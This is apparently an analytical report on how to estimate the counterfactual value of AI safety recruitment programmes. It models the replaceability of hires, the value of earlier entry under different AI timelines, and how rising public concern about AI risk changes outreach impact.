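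Nobody knows which distribution best describes output in AI safety. 80,000 Hours had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspected that the best academic researchers are much further ahead of the rest. It also warned that applicants for a particular job may differ less than people in general, because people who would be terrible at it rarely apply and overqualified people look for something more senior.

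Employers also have to recognise the best applicant. If ability is normally distributed and an employer's assessments explain 25 per cent of the variation in later performance, the person they rank first will on average be only 0.18 standard deviations better than the person they rank second, half the gap between the two applicants who are actually best. Assessments in AI safety may be no better than that, since applications to MATS explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

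The gap is much smaller again when an employer hires several people at once.

| Spread of ability among 100 applicants | Best compared with second-best | Tenth compared with eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.36 standard deviations better | 0.06 standard deviations better |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 100 per cent better on average | 5 per cent better on average |

One organisation that was hiring ten people told 80,000 Hours that it had lots of similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. We would expect this under either distribution, so it is weak evidence about how far ahead the very best candidate was.

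A small difference in output can still matter a lot if managers are short of time. Christiano (2013) observed in draft notes on careers that someone who is two thirds as productive may be worth much less than two thirds as much, because they take just as much effort to train and manage.

### Where the runner-up goes

When an employer hires a recruit, the runner-up may get a job elsewhere and do better work there than whoever would otherwise have had it. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a software developer who takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, where they replace a less skilled developer, who in turn goes to Charity C and replaces someone barely qualified. Here is the same chain with invented figures for each person's output:

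| Employer | Output without the recruit | Output with the recruit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| Charity B | 85 | 95 | 10 |
| Charity C | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| All three | 250 | 280 | 30 |

The recruit added 30 across all the charities, the difference between their own output of 100 and the 70 of the person who ends up without a job. Counting only the change at Charity A would give 5. If the person without a job instead took a post at a fourth charity that would otherwise have stayed empty, the recruit would have added all 100, because nobody would be left without a job. This calculation is correct only if each person is equally productive at every charity and all the posts are equally important.

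The same reasoning applies to grants. In their assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin wrote that the value of funding a new researcher depends on how much better their project is than the next most valuable one. A reader replied that a new project displaces the weakest project that would otherwise have been funded, not the next best. Suppose a funder can afford only ten projects, worth 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10, and someone proposes a new one worth 95. The funder drops the project worth 10, so the gain is 85. Comparing the new project with the next best, worth 90, would give a gain of only 5. Holton agreed and said he had meant the same thing.

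Chains of displacement end in one of two ways. Somebody may take a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, in which case the field has gained a worker. Or somebody may leave the field, in which case it has the same number of workers as before. The chance of the first outcome is:

c = u ÷ [1 − (1 − u) × (1 − l)]

- u is the chance that a job would have stayed empty if the person hired had not taken it.
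- l is the chance that a displaced person leaves the field instead of finding another job in it.

If u is 20 per cent and l is 30 per cent, c is about 0.45. Displaced people who share the recruit's aims will probably look harder for another way to help. If that reduces l to 10 per cent, c rises to 0.71. But looking harder only helps if there is work that nobody else would do. When u is zero, c is also zero, because the displaced people either keep taking jobs from one another or leave.

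To get r, we also need to allow for the recruit being better than the person who leaves:

r = c + (1 − c) × g

Here g is the difference between the recruit's output and the output of the person who leaves, as a fraction of the recruit's output. In the three-charity example, c is 0 and g is 0.3, so r is 0.3.

The person who leaves may still do some good. If they share the recruit's aims, they might donate to safety research or work on another serious problem. The recruit may also have left useful work behind, just as larger Army bonuses for combat soldiers drew people out of other Army jobs. An evaluator who cares about more than the size of the field should count both the good done by the person who leaves and the work the recruit gave up.

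A programme can raise its r by helping the people it rejects. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* argues that rejection letters should give people who are a good fit for the field a clear next step. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests listing similar programmes that are open to applications, and letting people who narrowly miss one fellowship skip the first round at another. These ideas are cheap and would probably reduce l.

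### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

Research fellowships are very competitive. Pivotal, which runs one, accepts about 3 per cent of its applicants and says that 1 to 5 per cent is normal for similar programmes. MATS made offers to about 6 per cent for summer 2026. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, a job advert from an AI governance research organisation, describes the challenge of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, or one in 500.

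These figures exaggerate how easy it is to replace junior researchers, because many people apply to several programmes and can be counted more than once. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Reviewers have little time for each application, so they may reject some people who are just as good as those they accept. But if they leave places empty, they evidently don't believe that the next-best applicant would do nearly as well.

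Fellows who want jobs afterwards face a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations mostly hire people who need little supervision, even when they could afford more staff. In the short run, this makes the number of junior posts nearly fixed. A few larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

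Interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, because AI would do more of it. MATS describes its findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject held up.

Advertised jobs show a similar pattern. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent, or about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. Eleven adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four. The sample is small and leaves out jobs that organisations fill through their networks. It also covers only one day, so we can't tell whether the senior posts were hard to fill or simply more numerous.

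Generalists, who run operations, manage programmes or recruit others, seem much harder to replace. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many openings for them attract hundreds of applicants but almost nobody who meets the employer's needs, although it describes this evidence as anecdotal. Employers usually want someone who understands AI safety well, and few applicants from outside the field do.

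*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey of people who run organisations in the field, found that employers struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. But this shortage may not last. Several respondents said that for roles outside technical research, a course or fellowship can be enough preparation for someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience.

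Some generalists could have an r above 1. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to grow. If hiring one lets it take on three researchers who would otherwise have left the field, the field gains four people.

The funding bar depends on grantmakers' time as well as money. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) states that more funding is available for ambitious projects than ever before. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, and reports that they are so busy that they leave promising opportunities unfunded. A new project may therefore displace another by taking a grantmaker's time, even if there is enough money for both.

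GovAI also believes there is more important work to do than there are organisations to do it. It offers would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding from its partners. This offer suggests that GovAI doesn't think there are already too many founders, but it was advertising the role and so had a reason to stress the need. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence either way on whether the field has too few founders.

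Funding could also shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of many major donors depends heavily on AI companies. Chen asked how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person reported getting an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. After such a crash, employers might freeze hiring, which would push r towards zero for most recruits.

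### Values for three kinds of recruit

None of this evidence measures r directly. The values below are judgements, and readers can replace the inputs with their own.

| Recruit | Post would have stayed empty (u) | Displaced person leaves the field (l) | Recruit's advantage over the person who leaves (g) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher, low | 5% | 50% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Junior researcher, central | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.3 |
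| Junior researcher, high | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Generalist, low | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Generalist, central | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Generalist, high | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0.9 |

For a junior researcher, u is low because the number of supervisors limits the number of posts and most employers have several good candidates. It is above zero because some fellowships don't fill all their places. The high value is plausible for someone whose research is unusually good, or who needs so little supervision that an employer would create a post for them. For a recruit who mainly needs a mentor, u is closer to the low value.

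The central value for a generalist applies to someone who already understands AI safety well. A capable administrator without that background competes with hundreds of similar people and may have an r nearer to 0.3. A displaced generalist is more likely to leave the field than a displaced researcher, because generalists have fewer fellowships to fall back on and can more easily find work elsewhere.

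A founder draws funding and staff away from other work instead of displacing a runner-up, so the calculation is different. Suppose a new organisation produces 100 units of useful work. Without it, its funding would have supported a project worth 10 units and its staff would have added 15 elsewhere, so the net gain is 75. A 10 per cent chance that someone else would have started a similar organisation lowers the expected gain to 67.5, which makes r about 0.7. If the displaced project and the staff's other work were worth 25 units each, and the chance of a similar organisation were 20 per cent, r would be 0.4. If they were worth 5 units each and nobody else would have started a similar organisation, r would be 0.9.

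These figures apply only to founders whose organisations succeed. They are also shares of output. A good founder's output may be many times that of a junior researcher, so an evaluator has to account for the difference in output separately.

Programmes could narrow these ranges by asking the employers who hire their alumni, "If this person had turned you down, would you have filled the post within six months? Who was the runner-up, and how much worse would they have been?" Christiano also suggests asking employers to describe their marginal hire, the person they would only just take on. Employers probably exaggerate how special their choices were, so some answers are worth checking against what happened when a top candidate turned them down.

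The evaluator could then find out, with the employers' help, what the runners-up did next. Suppose the employers of 20 alumni say that five of the posts would have stayed empty, and a year later six of the runners-up for the other 15 have left the field. Then u is 25 per cent and l is 40 per cent, so c is about 0.45. Twenty cases are too few for a precise answer, and the jobs the runners-up went on to take may be easier or harder to fill than the first ones. But the check would take only a few days of emails, and no AI safety programme seems to have published anything like it.

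## Valuing earlier entry when time may be short

Accounting for replaceable jobs usually lowers the estimate of what a programme added, but accounting for timing can raise it again, because many of the people who would have entered the field anyway did so sooner because of the programme. In the formula for entrant-equivalents, this benefit depends on *a*, the value of entering earlier as a fraction of the value of a new entrant. Estimating *a* requires a view about how long work in AI safety will continue to matter.

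In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Catherine Brewer estimated that she entered the field about six months sooner because of such work, and Julian Hazell thought he would probably have entered anyway, but more slowly. Counting only people who would not otherwise have entered would leave both of them out. But if AI is going to transform the world in five years, six months is a tenth of the time left.

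### What a year sooner is worth

Suppose that someone in AI safety does one unit of useful work a year, and that at some point such work will stop mattering. AI systems might take over the research, people might already have made the decisions that count, or a catastrophe might have happened. If this comes at a constant yearly rate h, the chance that the work still matters after t years is exp(−ht), where exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x. The expected value of a career that starts now is the total over all future years:

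value of starting now = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ht) dt = 1 ÷ h

Someone who starts D years later misses the first D years:

value of starting D years later = exp(−hD) ÷ h

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by the value of starting now gives:

a = 1 − exp(−hD)

If D is 1 and h is 0.05, *a* is about 0.05, so bringing 20 people into the field a year sooner is worth about as much as adding one new entrant. If h is 0.2, *a* is about 0.18, and bringing in five or six people a year sooner has about the same value. Brewer's six months would be worth 2.5 per cent of a new entrant if h is 0.05 and 9.5 per cent if h is 0.2.

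The rate *h* should include only events whose timing doesn't depend on when the person started. Many people leave the field after a few years, but someone who starts a year later tends to leave a year later too, so turnover lowers the value of both careers without changing *a*. Retirement is different because it comes at a certain age. In the rough calculation based on 80,000 Hours' figures for 2017, two years out of a 30-year career made *a* about 0.07. With the same career and an *h* of 0.2, *a* would be about 0.33.

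A fixed deadline makes the calculation simpler. If work matters for exactly five more years, entering a year earlier adds a fifth of that time. Someone who would otherwise have entered after the deadline counts as a new entrant, even if they were certain to join eventually.

| Entry brought forward by | h = 0.05 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | Deadline in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 10% | 22% | 10% |
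| 1 year | 5% | 18% | 39% | 20% |
| 2 years | 10% | 33% | 63% | 40% |
| 5 years | 22% | 63% | 92% | 100% |

These percentages apply only to people who would definitely have entered anyway, whereas Hazell said "probably". If someone had a 10 per cent chance of never entering and would otherwise have entered a year later, the programme added 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.26 of a new entrant at an h of 0.2. At an h of 0.05 it added 0.14, of which 0.1 comes from the chance that they would never have entered. When timelines are long, an evaluator should therefore put more effort into estimating that chance than into working out whether someone entered eight or twelve months sooner.

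The formula also leaves out what the person would have done if they had started later. Adam Kaufman took time off from Harvard to stay at Redwood Research, and Marius Hobbhahn paused his PhD. If studying during those months would have made them better researchers, the table overstates the gain from starting sooner.

### A larger share of a smaller total

Short timelines increase *a* mainly by making new entrants less valuable. When h is 0.05, a new entrant does 20 years of useful work on average, and starting a year sooner adds 0.98 years. When h is 0.2, a new entrant does only five years on average, and starting a year sooner adds 0.91 years. The benefit of starting sooner is nearly the same in both cases, but as a share of the new entrant's value it rises from a twentieth to almost a fifth.

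This makes it risky to compare figures in entrant-equivalents that use different rates. BlueDot's 2022 course, for example, had 20 likely new entrants and 85 people who already had tentative plans. If all 85 entered a year earlier because of the course, it added 24 entrant-equivalents at an h of 0.05 and 35 at an h of 0.2, before any allowance for replaceability. The course looks better by this measure when time is short, but it added about 480 expected years of work at the lower rate and about 180 at the higher one. A funder who wants to know whether a course is worth its cost should convert the result into years.

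### Time spent in training

Most recruits can't do useful work straight away. If someone needs d years of training first, the chance that their work will still matter when they finish is exp(−hd), so an evaluator should multiply the value of their career by that factor. A five-year PhD leaves 78 per cent of the value if h is 0.05 and 37 per cent if h is 0.2. The same factor applies to people whose entry is brought forward if they need the same training whenever they start.

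With a fixed deadline, training also makes an earlier start more important. If the deadline is five years away, someone who begins two years of training now will have three useful years, but only two if they begin a year later. A programme that gets them to start a year sooner adds a third of the value of their career, compared with a fifth if they needed no training.

Training is worth the wait if it improves someone's work enough. If d years of training make a person b per cent more productive, it pays off when:

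(1 + b ÷ 100) × exp(−hd) > 1

Trevor Levin (2026), who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, discusses a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40 per cent more effective. By this formula, the degree is worthwhile if h is below about 0.17.

Levin reaches different answers by changing how much each period matters. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, someone who starts work in January 2027 has seven years of work. Someone who takes the degree first has five years at 1.4 times the output, which is equivalent to the same seven years. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects about 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI to come before 2029, 25 per cent from 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent from 2033 to 2036 and the rest later. In Levin's example the degree makes no difference after 2036, so only the earlier periods count. With Greenblatt's weights, taking the degree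 first scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for starting at once.

But one person's work may count for more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it is easier to see which companies and politicians matter. Levin tries counting work from 2029 to 2036 at normal weight, earlier work at three times that weight, and later work at a third of it. The period before 2029 then has 44 per cent of the total weight, and the degree loses by 60 to 87. Levin says these multipliers could be totally wrong, since they come from a survey of Coefficient Giving's staff on a slightly different question.

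An evaluator who doesn't believe in a constant rate can use these weights instead of *h*. If a course leads someone to start useful work in January 2027 instead of January 2029, *a* is about 0.15 with Greenblatt's weights and 0.44 after Levin's adjustment.

### Is work worth more now or later?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the value of a year of work often depends on when it happens, and that the best timing depends on the kind of work. So far, this report has assumed that a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens, as long as it still matters.

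One reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about distant risks, so they may spend years on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. There are four reasons to act early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it comes. Skills and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they are developed early. Work that brings in more workers can grow exponentially, and Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has to go through many stages in order, although Ord was least certain how much this matters.

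Ord concluded that recruitment should come early and most research on specific risks later. He thought it plausible that research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much. His argument supports early recruitment but doesn't show that recruits should start research as soon as possible. It also relied on surveys in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, enough time for several generations of recruits to recruit others.

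Ord also expected growth to level off once the people easiest to reach had joined. Some of an early recruiter's hundred hours may therefore come from people who would have joined before that point anyway. One reader commented that a movement needs real research to attract people who want to do research, so research and recruitment are hard to separate.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and fieldbuilding organisation in San Francisco, takes nearly the opposite view of research. Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) treats research done a year from now as 20 per cent less valuable than research done today. This is equivalent to an h of about 0.22, so entering a year sooner is worth 20 per cent as much as adding a new entrant. The discount mostly reflects how new areas of machine learning develop, rather than the chance that time runs out. These areas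 often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher works on neglected questions and can influence everyone who comes later. The organisation suggests that if research on the inner mechanisms of models had begun a year sooner, the area might now have 20 per cent more researchers. It considers even a 30 per cent annual discount plausible, and says that short timelines would raise the rate further.

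The interpretability example concerns the founding of a new area, but most recruits join an existing one. McAleese estimated that technical staff grow by 21 per cent a year. If the value of an additional researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, that growth reduces it by about 17 per cent a year, which is close to the 20 per cent rate.

The discussion of Ord's article raises a good objection to this. If early researchers do the easiest work, they leave harder work for those who come later, so the field as a whole may gain little. An early start helps more if it makes the field grow faster, or if the easy work would not otherwise have been finished in time.

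The discount has a large effect on programmes for students, who may not do research for years. The Center for AI Safety adjusted its estimates of value per dollar for discounting, lower productivity early in a career and people leaving AI research. The estimates fell about fifty-fold for an undergraduate course and a stipend scheme, about seventy-fold for a high-school fellowship, and only about twenty-fold for a university group whose members included PhD students. Discounting probably accounts for most of these reductions. In the model's simplest example, students start doing research two years from now and stop 60 years from now. A discount of 20 per cent a year reduces those 58 years to the equivalent of 2.9, a twenty-fold cut before the other two adjustments.

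Other people think later research will be more valuable, because researchers will have more advanced models to study and better concepts for understanding them. The Center for AI Safety compares its own view with that of someone who thinks research gains 20 per cent in value each year. A student about to begin the third year of university would finish a PhD in roughly eight years. On the Center's view, it would then take six years of research to make up for losing one year today, compared with 0.23 of a year on the other view.

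The Center replies that language models already show forms of deception, so they are useful to study now, and that tests and benchmarks should still work on later systems. This was a reasonable answer in 2023, and it is stronger now that models are much more capable. Even if later years are worth more, a year gained still has value. Suppose the deadline is in five years and each year's work is worth 20 per cent more than the year before. The first year then accounts for 13 per cent of the total value, compared with 20 per cent if every year were worth the same.

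### How quickly people become useful

Published evidence on the time from first contact to useful work consists mostly of individual stories, and the measured time depends heavily on which event it is counted from. Hobbhahn began research about seven years after someone gave him *Superintelligence*. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, came across effective altruism at 14 and did his first AI safety internships about seven years later. He considers his work in the first internship nearly useless in itself.

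People can enter the field much faster once they are ready to commit. Max Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming. At a workshop in 2022, he met someone who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. This led to an internship, and he had a job offer from Open Philanthropy by the time he graduated.

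A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked whether short timelines should lead people to do research themselves instead of recruiting. Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved, so most recruitment still looks very good on very short timelines. She made a partial exception for high-school students, although someone else replied that they too sometimes take less than a year.

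As a funder, Bergal has seen many careers, but she is more likely to hear about people who succeeded quickly than about those still trying. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, respondents typically took two to four years to come to an adviser's attention. If h is 0.2, someone who needs one year keeps 82 per cent of their value and someone who needs three keeps 55 per cent.

Another commenter on the same post thought that perhaps half of those who take up AI safety over the coming year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. They would therefore already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. Someone replied that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research, and that capable newcomers will use AI to learn faster. The commenter agreed that their own argument applies much less to policy and communications, but thought that people who can't contribute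 to research will struggle to find mentors.

This prediction is compatible with Bergal's experience. A newcomer could become useful within a year and be overtaken by AI the year after, and people who became useful quickly in 2022 did not have to keep up with the AI systems of 2026. If the commenter is right about half of new researchers, an evaluator should roughly halve the value of a programme that trains them, before applying any discount for delay. However, the 50 per cent estimate is a guess, and people can help to direct or check the work of AI systems that are better at research than they are.

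The results of Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey may seem to support recruiting people much younger. On average, respondents had first heard the ideas at 20 but thought the best age would have been about 16. Many wished they had known before choosing what to study at university. Only five people, about 3 per cent of those who answered, wished they had heard later. The average includes some odd answers, including three zeros, but the median was also about 16.

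These answers describe what would have been best for the respondents' own lives, but a recruiter has to choose between people who are 16 now and people who are 20 now. If both would start useful work at 22, the 16-year-old keeps 74 per cent of their value at an h of 0.05, and the 20-year-old keeps 90 per cent. At an h of 0.2, the figures fall to 30 and 67 per cent. Even after allowing for biases in memory, Rose saw the answers as a meaningful reason to think better of high-school outreach, though this reasoning was more persuasive in 2020 than it is now.

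### Which rate to use

Forecasts made in 2026 imply very different values of h. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. He concludes that a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80 per cent of its value, which implies an h of about 0.045. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval is three to 100 years.

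In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI much sooner. In November they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, largely because of new evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If human work on safety stopped mattering at that point, h would be between about 0.38 and 0.92.

| Source of the rate | h | Expected useful years for someone who starts now | Value of entering a year sooner (*a*) | Value left after two years' training |
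|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.045 | 22 | 4% | 91% |
| Center for AI Safety's discount | 0.22 | 4.5 | 20% | 64% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 35% chance | 0.38 | 2.6 | 31% | 47% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 65% chance | 0.92 | 1.1 | 60% | 16% |

The last two rows probably understate how long work will matter, because people may still have important decisions to make after AI can do most office jobs, and governments or companies may slow AI development. But Ord's rate may be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected less than occurred. Ord also published his estimate in March, before much of the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' minds was available.

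An evaluator who is unsure about h should average the years of work added by earlier entry and by a new entrant separately, then divide the first average by the second. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. Entering a year sooner adds 0.88 of a year of useful work on average, and a new entrant adds 11 years (the average of 20 and 2), so *a* is 8 per cent. Averaging the two values of *a* directly would give 22 per cent, which is too high because new entrants do most of their expected work when h is 0.05 and *a* is low. If each year of work counts three times as much when timelines are short, *a* rises from 8 to 13 per cent.

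*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough note, questions whether work counts for more when timelines are short, since longer timelines give the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. It concludes that experienced people who can immediately reduce the risk of an AI takeover should probably focus on short timelines, but that funders may do more good by planning for medium ones. It also considers outreach to students much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045.

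*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues that most people in non-technical AI safety work should switch to efforts that could slow AI development within six to twelve months. A course that starts next spring and leads to jobs a year later would miss that period. Ord told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, but rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results quickly.

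The choice of rate matters most when a programme can recruit either students or experienced professionals. Suppose a student needs four years before doing useful work and a professional needs six months. To be worth as much as the professional, the student has to be 1.2 times as good if h is 0.05 and nearly six times as good if h is 0.5.

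## Adjusting for public attention to AI risk since 2023

Shorter timelines are one reason an estimate made a few years ago may no longer hold. Another is that many more people now hear about AI risk without a recruiter's help. Marius Hobbhahn became interested in it after someone handed him *Superintelligence* in 2015. A student today could come across it in the news, in an election campaign or while using a chatbot. If more people would enter the field unaided, a course's counterfactual impact can differ from what it was in 2021, even if its teaching hasn't changed.

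Public attention to AI risk complicates some of the best evidence on recruitment. When BlueDot followed up on its 2022 course, it found 20 people working in AI safety who had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and BlueDot looked them up in January 2024, so more than a year of AI news could have changed their minds without the course.

### Worry rose first, applications later

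The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026). It has barely changed since, though it is still rising among adults under 30, the age group from which student groups recruit.

People can worry about AI's effects on jobs or schools without thinking about catastrophe. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about extinction specifically, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2025) found that this concern grew during 2025. By 2026 it had risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives, almost the same as in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)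 reports that 73 per cent are concerned about a potential threat to human survival. We can't treat this as a rise from YouGov's 46 per cent, because the pollsters asked different questions. "Concerned" is also vague, because some people who choose it think extinction is likely and others only think it would be terrible.

Applications to AI safety programmes have grown recently. Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Completed applications to MATS rose by 23 per cent between the summers of 2024 and 2025 and by 52 per cent the year after, according to counts in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026).

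| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Completed applications for the summer round of MATS | | | 1,184 | 1,454 | 2,210 |
| People working in AI safety (McAleese) | 400 | | | 1,100 | |

General worry about AI levelled off in 2023, so it probably doesn't explain why applications surged in 2026. Kairos says many applicants mention recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also finds that far more people now understand the danger of losing control of AI.

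But counts of applications exaggerate the number of new people who could join the field. About a quarter of those who applied to MATS in 2026 had applied before, many people apply to several programmes at once, and AI has made applications easier to write. Kairos reports that many of the additional applications are weaker, and that the number of strong ones has grown more slowly. MATS scored applicants on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched its own. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (MATS, 2026) reports that mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. People made anxious about AI by the news may not be worried about the problems the field works on.

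The number of jobs has grown much more slowly than the number of applications. In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, Kidd (2025) put the growth in applications to MATS at 70 per cent a year and asked whether AI safety was growing at the same rate. His figure is well above the 23 per cent in the table, so he may have included unfinished applications or looked at a longer period. He also cited a figure from BlueDot that its applications were growing 4.7-fold a year. By McAleese's count, neither the technical nor the non-technical side of the field grows by much more than 30 per cent a year.

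McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025. He counted 604, about 25 per cent more, partly because he included organisations he had previously left out. Public attention may have sped up hiring, but there is no sign of a sudden jump by 2025.

### Why outreach might add less than it did

Suppose a student group introduced 50 people to AI risk in 2019, and most of them would not otherwise have heard of it for years. If 40 of this year's 50 new members had read about AI risk before their first meeting, the group's introduction made a difference to at most ten of them. The group may still help the other 40 in other ways.

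Politics now brings AI risk to the attention of people who never looked for it. Less than three weeks before the American midterm elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that pro-safety groups had become a major source of campaign money. The news also reaches people repeatedly, so someone who ignored an article about AI risk in spring might be persuaded by another in autumn. They can then choose from many more courses and fellowships than existed in 2021.

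Repeated exposure also reduces the value of bringing people in sooner. If someone who missed a course in 2021 would have taken two more years to enter the field, and a similar person today would take six more months, *a* falls from 33 to 10 per cent at an *h* of 0.2. Shorter timelines partly offset this. If *h* has since risen to 0.5, those six months are worth 22 per cent of a new entrant.

Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. If that urgency comes from the news, similar people who never took part in a Kairos programme are probably starting to have an impact sooner too. Kairos would then be responsible for only some of the improvement, and perhaps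 for little of it.

### Why it might add as much or more

Most people who worry about AI do nothing about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so about 2 per cent did both. Voting is different from choosing a career, but few people will change jobs over something that isn't among their main concerns at an election.

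Some people who care a lot don't know that the field exists. Max Nadeau didn't know anyone was working on the dangers of human-level AI until he met the AI safety community at Harvard. He told Bergal that this contact was "really counterfactual". He was already concerned, so more news about AI might not have helped him, but he needed someone to show him what he could do. If many more people are now in his position, a recruiter who can find them can achieve more than before. 80,000 Hours says that anyone making the case for working on AI risk won't be starting from scratch.

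Kairos says that short in-person workshops are the best method it knows for moving people who have already encountered AI safety into full-time work in the field. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. It gives no conversion rates and made the claim while hiring workshop staff, but the claim fits the effect a 2022 workshop had on Nadeau.

People who are persuaded now also have access to more money and some new kinds of post. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for placements of six weeks to six months, paid at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, with no background in machine learning required. An established physicist who became worried about AI in 2021 had far fewer options. 80,000 Hours thinks a stock market listing by Anthropic could plausibly lead to a surge of donations to AI safety.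 A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who expects something similar argued that once money is plentiful, good people and projects become scarce, and recruiters supply both. The new money only helps if it pays for posts and mentors, which are in short supply for junior researchers.

Interest in AI also draws people into work that makes it more powerful. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in staff and funding, and can pay some employees millions of dollars. A reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of AI capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. Many of the programmers who got interested in AI after 2022 would therefore have joined AI companies if nobody had told them about safety work. Someone who thinks capabilities work increases the danger should value recruiting one of these programmers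 more highly than recruiting someone who would otherwise have gone into finance.

### The share and the number

Both arguments can be right, because one is mainly about the share of entrants who would have come anyway and the other is about how many people outreach adds. If a programme reaches N people, and a share p₀ would enter the field without it and p₁ with it, then:

people added = N × (p₁ − p₀)

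share who would have come anyway = p₀ ÷ p₁

The table shows a hypothetical programme that reaches 1,000 people at a time. The middle column shows what might happen if public attention made people easier to persuade, and the last column shows what might happen if public attention, rather than the programme, accounted for most of the persuasion.

| | Before public attention | After, if people are easier to persuade | After, if few still need persuading |
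|---|---|---|---|
| Enter without the programme | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| Enter with the programme | 30 (3%) | 90 (9%) | 50 (5%) |
| People added | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Share who would have come anyway | 33% | 44% | 80% |

If people are easier to persuade, the programme adds 50 people instead of 20, even though the share who would have come anyway rises from 33 to 44 per cent. If reaching 1,000 people costs $100,000, the cost of each added person falls from $5,000 to $2,000. An evaluator who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that the programme was getting worse.

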